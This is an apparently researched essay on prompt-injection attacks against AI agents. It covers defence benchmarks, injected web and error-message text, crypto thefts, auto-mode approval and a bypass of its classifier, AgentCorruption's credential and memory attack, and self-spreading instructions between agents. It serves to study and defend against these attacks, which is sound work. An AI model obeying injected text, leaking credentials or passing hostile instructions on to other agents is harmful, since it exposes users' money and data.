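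The result is suggestive, but the test was small. The two rates represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two sets of results were independent. The researchers tried four combinations of model and training method. In the other three, the gap was only one or two tasks, and in one of those it favoured the larger collection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected model. The rates therefore measure failures at known weak spots and are of little use for estimating how often an ordinary task would fail.

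A large collection of attacks can still help train a strong defence. The researchers built their own attacker, which earns an extra reward when a working attack uses a new technique. It collected 8,299 attacks from Qwen3-4B, more than either rival, and training on them gave the best defence in all four combinations. The complete PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. With this method, fixed attacks in the AgentDojo simulation succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, but the adaptive searches still hijacked up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. A determined attacker might do better, since both searches relied on small models and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE.

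An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it does less. Without a matching figure for completed tasks, the rate can make an agent that often fails at its work look secure. One of the retrained models, based on Llama 3.1, completed 15 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 40 per cent before the training, and was harder to hijack partly because it gave up so often. The PIPETTE-trained models did not have this problem, and OpenAI likewise found no loss of ability in GPT-5.6.

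### Which attackers face a harder task

The newest models are harder to hijack per attempt than those of a year ago, and the evidence of improvement is strongest against attackers who reuse known injections. Someone who copies a published attack into a web page will now usually fail against the best models. On the Gray Swan benchmark, which consists entirely of attacks that worked on other models, a single attempt on Opus 5 succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on its predecessor in that test, and attackers who can choose their victim can look for a product that runs an older or cheaper model. Attacks on the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4 and 43.9 per cent of the time.

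Attackers who can keep trying now need more attempts, but they can still succeed. In the coding test, Shade needed an average of about 14 attempts for each success against Opus 4.8 and about 180 against Opus 5. That increase would hinder a person writing each injection by hand more than someone running an automated tool. Anthropic argues that real attackers seldom know the details of their target and risk detection if they try repeatedly. Attackers can avoid some of that risk by practising elsewhere. Before attacking an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red tested its injections on a simulation. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents.

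Defences have reduced the success of new kinds of attack the least. Choi and colleagues' false-data attack, for example, often worked on a model that resisted almost every ordinary injection. Tests built from earlier attacks cannot measure resistance to the next new kind, however many attempts they include.

The coding test also suggests that flaws are becoming harder to find, but gives mixed evidence on whether they are becoming rarer. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate per attempt fell by 92 per cent, but the number of scenarios that Shade could break within 200 attempts fell by only 43 per cent, from 23 to 13. A persistent attacker can therefore still break most of the scenarios that were vulnerable before, but each now takes many more attempts. With extended thinking switched off, the number of broken scenarios fell much further, from 38 to eight, which looks more like flaws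 becoming rarer. However, a scenario that survives 200 attempts might still fail on the 2,000th, and attempts are becoming cheaper to run.

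## Evidence from attacks on real users

Controlled tests show how easily attackers can hijack an agent, but not how often they try or how much damage they do. Reports of real attacks could help, but they often merge three things: hostile text that someone has published, hostile text that a user's agent has read, and harm to the user. The number of incidents the public hears about depends on every step in between:

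known incidents = hostile texts × agents reading each text × share that obey × share noticed and reported

Suppose attackers publish 1,000 hostile pages, 50 agents visit each one, and 0.2 per cent of those visits end in a hijacking, which was Opus 5's rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark. That makes 100 hijackings. If victims notice and report one in 20, the public hears of five. If the number of pages then rises by 32 per cent while the hijacking rate halves, hijackings fall to 66, although someone who counted only pages would think the danger was growing.

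### Hostile text in circulation

The 32 per cent in that example is the real increase in malicious injections that Google found between November 2025 and February 2026. Its threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the English-speaking web with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. They first looked for phrases typical of injections, but most matches were harmless because security articles and research papers quote the same phrases. They then used Google's Gemini model to check whether the text was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

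Google did not publish the numbers behind that percentage. The rise could have been from 100 injections to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, and either would be a tiny share of the archive. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. A larger second snapshot would contain more injections even if they were no more common, and that alone could explain the rise. The archive omits most social media. The search could miss injections with unusual wording, and it would miss the false-data attacks that Choi and colleagues devised, because they contain no command.

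Most of the injections Google found were pranks or attempts by site owners to shape summaries, promote a business or keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data, and others to delete the user's files, but Google thought most of these were experiments or pranks too. It saw little sign that attackers were copying the data-theft techniques researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns either. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

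Other attackers want money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a site made to look like documentation for a programming library, with hidden text telling agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler linked it to nine similar sites. It also found a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text presenting the site as genuine. Zscaler does not say how many pages it searched, so these eleven sites cannot show how common such pages are.

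Zscaler did not identify any victims either. It built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no real money and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid. Two models misjudged the fake DeBank site, though none did when Zscaler also supplied the real one. The test took place in a sandbox, although Zscaler says it demonstrates "measurable real-world impact". The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger sums than the site requested. Even a payment of the requested amount could have come from a person, because the site shows human visitors the same payment options.

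Findings like these can easily be misreported as evidence of harm. The OECD's AI incident monitor uses AI-generated summaries. One entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), attributes "financial losses" to the two campaigns, though Zscaler had not shown that they caused any.

Microsoft (2026) found legitimate businesses using a similar technique. Over 60 days, it reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and links. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Freely available tools generate such buttons. Microsoft does not say how many links it reviewed, how many people clicked or how many assistants saved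 the instruction. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

Evidence that security vendors gather from their own systems is suggestive at best. Their customers may not be typical, outsiders cannot check the data, and a vendor that improves its detection will report more attacks even if attackers do nothing new. Vendors also gain from making a threat look serious. Zscaler's post ends by naming the detection its product offers, and Microsoft's includes search queries for customers of its Defender security software. Google also has products to promote, but it searched a public archive, so others could repeat the search.

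### Hostile text that reached an agent

The clearest case of hostile text reaching a user's agent involves Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents With Requests for Sensitive Local Data* (2026) reports that a developer had been using the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when some requests began to fail. The error messages contained instructions for his AI agent to send back his login name and public IP address, along with the agent's model, current task and operating instructions.

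The developer repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's identity, and the same text came back. On 2 December 2026 Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the prompts, described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop using prompts as countermeasures. It blamed a high rate of requests, although the developer had also received the text after a single request.

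The evidence covers one developer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer supplied none of the information, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received data from anyone else's agent. The case therefore shows that the text reached the developer's agent, but not that it caused harm. A search like Google's would not have found the text, because it appeared only in replies to a particular tool. The reply came from the provider's own servers, so a defence that trusts known services would have let it through.

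### Confirmed losses

A loss counts as confirmed if money or data went missing and there is good evidence that a prompt injection caused it. A theft in May 2026 appears to meet both conditions. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker used a Morse code message on X to trick Grok and Bankrbot, an agent that can move cryptocurrency, into transferring tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. That summary is AI-generated, but transfers on the network involved are public, so anyone can check that the tokens moved. The attacker apparently addressed the agents directly, so the theft is weak evidence about the indirect injections that most of the published flaws involve.

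In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Landymore (2026) wrote in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* that the scheme involved a "hijacked AI tool". *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance's own phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling".

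By Binance's account, a Binance engineer downloaded a tampered program in June, and the attackers learned from this who worked on the company's wallet team. In September a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download an "assignment" that infected his work computer. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over two colleagues' machines. Nine days later they launched the theft from one of those machines, using credentials stolen from the other. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that Binance froze about $2.85 billion in assets.

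It is not publicly known whether the attackers hijacked the AI tool through prompt injection. They may not have needed to, since they controlled an engineer's computer and could have given the tool instructions in his name or tampered with its software. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Its co-chief executive also said that the company had loosened some staff permissions during its push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026). Excessive access may have contributed, but it would have helped the attackers whichever method they used. Binance has invited three outside firms to audit its security, and their findings could show whether prompt injection was involved, if Binance publishes them.

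| Case | Hostile text found | Read by a user's agent | Harm from prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's web search | Yes, number not published | Not measured | None shown |
| Zscaler's payment and impersonation sites | Yes, 11 sites | Only in Zscaler's own tests | None shown |
| Microsoft's memory prompts | Yes, 50 prompts from 31 companies | Not measured | None shown |
| Alibaba Cloud's error messages | Yes | Yes, in one developer's case | None shown |
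| Grok and Bankrbot | Yes | Yes | $150,000 to $200,000 |
| Binance | Not public | Not public | $6.3 billion stolen, but injection not established |

### Why so few losses are known

Researchers have demonstrated dozens of ways to hijack agents, yet confirmed losses are rare. Better defences are probably not the main reason. Google's first scan came three months after Rehberger published 29 reports on AI products, many describing flaws that vendors had not fixed. Attackers could have copied techniques that still worked, but Google found little sign that they had.

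One likely explanation is that attackers have easier methods. Ori Segal, head of the security firm Cybore, said that apart from the AI tool, every step of the Binance theft was a classic technique. "None of it required a model," he said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) puts cryptocurrency thefts in the first months of the year at more than $600 million and describes groups linked to North Korea using AI for deception, deepfakes and automated searches for flaws. Fooling people and finding ordinary bugs this way doesn't require hijacking a victim's agent.

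At $3 a payment, the scammers Zscaler found would need 50,000 payments to match even the lower estimate of the Grok theft. Google says that attackers used to consider indirect injection exotic and difficult, and that compromised AI systems often failed to carry out the harmful action reliably. It expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

Losses may also go unnoticed or unreported. Zscaler's research director, Amit Banker, told SC Media that the scammers may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Someone whose assistant recommends a company because of a planted memory has no obvious reason to suspect anything. Stolen data can leave a vendor's servers unseen, as in ShadowLeak. A company may discover a leak without finding out that an injection caused it. Many incidents also never receive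 a CVE number.

People who do suspect an attack may have reasons to keep quiet. Segal notes that an employee who ran a fake recruiter's file could not report it without admitting to job hunting on a company laptop. He had no evidence that this happened at Binance. Someone who had broken company rules by letting an agent act without approval might be just as reluctant.

The two explanations fit different kinds of harm. Large cryptocurrency thefts are hard to hide because the victim's balance drops and the transfers are often public, although the cause can stay hidden, as it has with Binance's AI tool. If criminals were regularly using injections to steal millions, more cases would probably have come to light, so easier methods better explain the lack of large thefts by injection. Small payments, copied files and biased advice are much harder to notice, so the lack of reports about them is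 weak evidence that they are rare.

If attackers are mostly choosing easier methods, the disclosed flaws show what they could do later. Losses could then rise sharply without any new flaws, for example if companies got better at spotting fake recruiters or gave agents control of more money. Fixing a flaw that nobody has exploited would still be worthwhile, but a year with few losses would not show that the fixes had worked.

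If losses are going unnoticed, the disclosed flaws may be a better guide to the current danger than the list of known victims. A vendor's statement that it knows of no exploitation would be useful evidence only if the vendor explained which logs it had searched and whether the attack would have appeared in them.

Vendors of hosted agents could help to distinguish between the explanations by publishing how many times their agents encountered known injections and how often the agents followed them. Few encounters would mean that attackers rarely tried, while many encounters in which agents seldom followed the injections would be evidence that defences worked. If agents often followed injections and few users complained, losses were going unnoticed.

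## What the trend predicts for more autonomous agents

As people give agents longer jobs with less supervision, the number of hijackings will still depend on how often agents encounter hostile text and how often they follow it. The newest models follow injected instructions less often than their predecessors did. But a more autonomous agent reads more outside text, asks for approval less often and may hold more powerful credentials, so hijackings could become more common or more harmful even as defences improve.

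### Risk over many exposures

Let p be the chance that one exposure to hostile text ends in a hijacking, and n the number of exposures over some period. If the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one hijacking is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure to hostile text has a 1 per cent chance (p) of hijacking an agent, ten exposures (n) give a 9.6 per cent risk of at least one hijacking. Suppose a new model cuts p to 0.1 per cent, but its user gives it so much more work that it meets hostile text 200 times. The risk nearly doubles, to 18.1 per cent, because exposure grew twentyfold while p fell only tenfold. While the risk is small, it is roughly p × n, so defences have to improve about as fast as exposure grows to keep it level.

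On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, the chance of at least one hijacking reaches 50 per cent after about 346 attempts against Opus 5 and 22 against Sol. Most hostile text on the web is probably cruder than the benchmark's attacks, so hijacking a typical user's agent would probably take more attempts.

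Nobody has published a typical user's n, which depends on how much outside text the agent reads and what share of it is hostile. If an agent reads 1,000 outside items a week and one in 10,000 is hostile, it encounters hostile text about five times a year. With p at 0.2 per cent, the yearly risk of a hijacking is about 1 per cent. One user might accept that risk, but among a million such users, about 10,000 would have their agents hijacked each year. If the agents read ten times as much, each user's yearly risk would approach 10 per cent.

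### One attack against every copy

Exposures are not really independent, because millions of people use agents that run the same few models, and a text that hijacks one copy may well hijack the rest. Suppose a million agents each read one hostile page, and p, the chance that a page hijacks an agent that reads it, is 0.1 per cent. If the outcomes are independent, attackers will hijack about 1,000 agents, and almost always between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose all the agents read the same page, and one such page in 1,000 works on every copy. The average is still 1,000 hijacked agents per page, but in every 1,000 pages, about 999 hijack no agents and one hijacks all million.

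This kind of dependence lowers the risk for an individual user. If a page's attack either always works or never does, meeting it 200 times is no more dangerous than meeting it once, so the risk stays at 0.1 per cent instead of rising to 18.1 per cent. The formula is most accurate when the exposures come from many attackers using different methods. Real attacks fall between these two cases. In the public competition, some attacks worked on many models, though not in every scenario.

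Attackers with an account on the same product can also test many injections in private and publish only one that works. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, needed about 180 attempts for each success against Opus 5 in the coding test, an average success rate of 0.56 per cent. If an attacker used that many attempts to find a text that works half the time, each of the next 1,000 agents to read it would have a 50 per cent chance of being hijacked. A low average success rate therefore protects people much less against attackers who can practise than against those who get only one try.

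Defenders also benefit when customers share a model, since a vendor that hosts its agent can block a working attack for all of them at once. The damage then depends on how long the vendor takes to notice the attack.

### How fast exposure is growing

The best public measure of how much work an agent can do alone is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

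The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If those margins also apply to the November estimates, growth is between eight- and thirteenfold a year, and the longest horizon is between 12 and 62 hours.

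If the amount of outside text an agent reads rises in proportion to task length, exposure per task also grows about tenfold a year. This is a rough upper estimate, because METR measures what models can do, mostly on software tasks, and people may continue to give them shorter ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement, which gives users a reason to keep checking that work. A long task may also involve little untrusted text, for example if the agent spends most of its time running a company's own tests.

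Longer tasks do not increase a user's total exposure if they only replace shorter ones. An agent that does one 27-hour job may read no more than an agent that does 27 one-hour jobs. Total exposure rises because people hand over more work, and the time horizon shows only how much more they could hand over. But with a single long job, the user looks at the result once instead of 27 times. An injection in the second hour then has 25 hours to act, and anything the agent writes to its notes can influence the rest of the job.

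Compared with tenfold annual growth in time horizons, defences have improved unevenly. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate per attempt fell about twelvefold in the coding test, but the chance of success within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark fell less than threefold. Two more years of tenfold growth would multiply exposure per task by 100. Even at the slower pace before 2024, about threefold a year according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, exposure would rise ninefold over the same period.

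### Automatic approval as the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action instead of the user and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

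Anthropic justified the change by arguing that people had largely stopped reviewing permission requests. It reports that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of them, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. It also paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions, without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change.

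The testers let 910 dangerous commands through and auto mode let 116 through, about an eighth as many. An agent could attempt nearly eight times as many such commands before auto mode let more through than the people it replaced. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. If dangerous commands rose by the same amount, the number getting through would still fall by 84 per cent. But if they rose tenfold a year, in line with the time horizon, the number getting through would return to its old level in about eleven months unless auto mode also improved.

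The experiment probably understates how well human reviewers perform. The testers were working on other people's projects, on a vendor's test system, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The commands were also obviously dangerous, while an attacker would try to make them look routine. Apollo Research, a UK safety start-up, gave auto mode a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12 per cent of them, and 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it. The 7 per cent figure includes attacks Apollo had shown to Anthropic. On a set Anthropic never saw, the stronger version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught.

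Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so part of the gap may reflect differences in the users and their tasks.

Other companies have reached the same conclusion about human approval. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security argues that reviewers soon lose concentration, and Google, Microsoft and IBM agree. All four have a commercial interest in this conclusion, because their AI products are worth more to customers when they need less supervision. Even so, an approval rate of 97 per cent is hard to reconcile with careful review, and most users must choose between an automated check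 and almost no check.

An automated check can fail in ways that a person would not. In late August, Johann Rehberger got past Claude's automated check, auto mode, with an attack in which a downloaded file ran as code without the agent noticing. Willison (2026) reports that in a few runs Claude spotted the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command to stop it. A person watching the session would probably have allowed that command.

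### How far one hijacking reaches

The number of hijackings is a poor measure of harm without knowing what each hijacked agent can access. On 8 October 2026 the security firm Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption, an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS platform on which companies run their own agents. KIberblick's *AgentCorruption* (2026) describes how an outsider with chat access to one public agent could get it to hand over its temporary AWS credentials. This was a direct injection, since the attacker typed to the agent.

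Those credentials carried AgentCore's default permissions, which covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could use them to read other agents' source code and private conversations, collect stored keys to outside services, and call agents that the company had never opened to the public. They also planted entries in other agents' long-term memory that made those agents take further instructions from an outside address. Although the stolen credentials expired within hours, these entries remained in the agents' memory.

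Suppose a company runs 40 agents that outsiders can chat with, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being hijacked in a given month. If each agent's permissions cover only itself, the company can expect 0.4 compromised agents a month. If one hijacking exposes all 40, the company has a 33 per cent chance each month of losing all of them. The average is then 13 compromised agents a month, 33 times as many, although no agent has become easier to hijack.

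The same arithmetic means that ordinary access control can prevent most of the harm. KIberblick points out that only the first step of AgentCorruption was new, and that cloud security teams have known for years that overly broad permissions are dangerous. Zenity reported the credential leak on 25 December 2025 and the permissions on 12 January 2026. In February AWS made the credentials harder to obtain from newly deployed agents. Zenity found the permissions unchanged on 22 June and much narrower on 29 September, so AWS narrowed them between 161 and 260 days after the report. AWS does not consider the issue a vulnerability and told reporters that the behaviour was expected and documented.

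### Instructions that spread between agents

An attacker can also reach more agents by making each hijacked one pass the instructions on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, tested whether this works through ordinary messages between agents. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief to spread. They counted another agent as infected only if its own memory file ended up advocating the belief. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

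In the second experiment, which resembles a large network, agents meet briefly in pairs and lose their conversation afterwards. The instructions persist only if they get into a file that the agent will read next time. If an infected agent passes them on in a share p of its meetings, they spread exponentially once each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. The researchers had a language model revise the instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread best. They found versions that worked for all four actions they chose, the most harmful being deleting a user's files and running an unknown installation script.

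In the experiment, the instructions spread much more often when agents saved them in SOUL.md, a file that became part of an agent's standing instructions each time it started. Agents that did this passed them on in 55 per cent of meetings, compared with 17 per cent for agents that saved them elsewhere. If each infected agent had three meetings, one infection at the higher rate would lead to about 150 new infections in the tenth generation, while one at the lower rate would almost certainly have died out by then. An obvious precaution is to stop agents from editing their own standing instructions, just as AWS had to stop Kiro from freely editing its own settings.

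A short warning in the standing instructions about self-spreading patterns of thought stopped nearly all infections. It held up even when the researchers evolved new instructions against it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the text. This is encouraging, but the researchers used a fairly simple method to search for a way round the warning. The warning works by making the agent suspicious, so it would not help against an attack that changed the file without persuading anyone. The researchers built a hybrid attack in which an installation script overwrote the file. It spread moderately well among agents running Gemini 3 Flash on an imitation social network, where instructions that relied on persuasion alone failed.

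More capable models were not always more resistant. Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass anything on and warned the other agent, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5 in the paired meetings. Agents with a task passed on less, mainly because the work distracted them, so an agent left running without a clear job may be the easiest to recruit. The researchers also examined Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading text but no evidence that any had been very successful. They consider the risk real but currently limited. For now, broad permissions like AgentCore's give attackers a more practical way to get from one agent to many.

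### Whether anyone can solve the problem

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI both doubt that prompt injection will ever be fully solved. The centre's David C doubts it because language models have no slot for data that is separate from instructions. In December 2025, OpenAI compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which people have reduced but never eliminated. That comparison allows for a great deal of progress, because most people can use email safely enough despite scams.

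Bruce Schneier, a security expert, took a harder line in August 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025): "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but he doesn't think it can be relied on. For example, he cannot see how any version of auto mode would catch a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions bring in a second, malicious package. He recommends running agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

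Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security who contributes to OWASP, also wants to limit what a hijacked agent can do. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports his view that protections designed for human operators can backfire with agents. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands made the attacker's job easier. Fogel considers Meta's "rule of two" helpful but incomplete. Under this rule, an agent may meet at most two of Willison's three conditions for data theft unless a person approves its actions. Some attacks need only two conditions, and Anthropic's experiment gives another reason to doubt the rule, which relies on human approval in the most dangerous cases.

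Anthropic's staff are the most optimistic. Shortly before the company published its tests of auto mode, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". She added that auto mode was far safer than the average human reviewer for the main risks, including prompt injection and data theft. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

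Much of this disagreement is about what to compare agents with. Schneier asks whether an agent can withstand a capable attacker, while Wu compares it with a tired user who approves nearly everything. Both can be right, and Anthropic itself says in its post that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Wu's claim about every attack is harder to defend. Rehberger's attack appeared within weeks and gave an outsider control of the agent's computer, although it was not a classic prompt injection. Schneier's verdict now overstates everyday risk, because copied attacks usually fail against the best models. But the evidence still favours his and Willison's position for an agent that handles valuable secrets and attracts skilled attackers.

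### Predictions so far

Few people have made predictions about agent hijacking that are precise enough to score. The clearest comes from Willison, who predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026. Challenger was the space shuttle that broke up in 1986 after NASA had kept flying with a known fault. By 5 December, no publicly confirmed case fitted the prediction. The Binance theft was large enough, but nobody has shown that it involved a prompt injection. If the outside audits show that it did, the prediction could still prove right.

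Forecasts of what agents can do have mostly been too cautious. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR wrote that her January 2026 predictions about software engineering seemed much too conservative a month later. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate still put growth at about tenfold a year.

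| Prediction | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "challenger disaster" for coding agents (Willison) | End of 2026 | No confirmed case, Binance unresolved |
| Progress in software engineering during 2026 (Planned Obsolescence) | End of 2026 | Too low, by the forecaster's own account |
| Slower growth in time horizons (*METR time horizons now 10x year*) | End of 2027 | Not yet visible |

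Together, these three predictions suggest that exposure may grow faster than forecasters expect, while a disaster may take longer to arrive than the known flaws imply. Three predictions are too few to support a general rule, but the combination fits the evidence from real attacks, where criminals have so far had easier ways to steal than hijacking agents.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The three forecasts below depend on stated conditions, and the percentages are rough judgements, not the output of a model.

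If leading agents still read instructions and outside text through the same model, there is about an 85 per cent chance that in each of 2027 and 2028 researchers will publish at least one new kind of injection that hijacks a leading agent in more than 10 per cent of attempts. This assumes that vendors continue to train mainly against known attacks and that outsiders can still test the products. Choi and colleagues' false-data attack, which worked about half the time, is a recent precedent. A write-up each year that counts failed attempts as well as successes would confirm the forecast. A year without one would refute it, most convincingly if well-paid public competitions had also invited new methods and found none. The forecast would no longer apply if vendors made it standard to design agents that keep instructions separate from outside text, though Android's decline in memory flaws suggests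 that the benefits would take years to spread through existing products.

Large losses are harder to predict because they depend on what criminals choose to do. A victim or investigator will probably confirm a loss of more than $10 million from an indirect injection by the end of 2028 (about 65 per cent likely). This forecast assumes that companies give agents control of more money and credentials, and that exposure grows at least as fast as the chance of a successful injection (p) falls. It also assumes that fake recruiters, stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws become less profitable, or that automation makes injections as cheap to use as those methods. Confirmation would need a court filing, regulator's report or technical account that identifies the hostile text and traces the loss to it. If no such case appears by the deadline, the forecast is wrong, and vendors' logs could show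 whether agents resisted many attacks or rarely met any.

If platforms still run many agents under shared permissions, an attacker who hijacks one will more often reach the others through those permissions than by persuading them. Researchers will very probably disclose another flaw like AgentCorruption on a major platform by the end of 2028 (about 90 per cent). Self-spreading text that takes over more than 1,000 agents at separate organisations, without the help of conventional malicious code, is much less likely (about 15 per cent). The lower estimate assumes that developers keep using warnings like the one Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, and that most agents don't take instructions from strangers' agents. Early signs that it is too low would be text that spreads among warned agents in a repeat of that study, or an outbreak on a real network like Moltbook that survives several changes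 of host.
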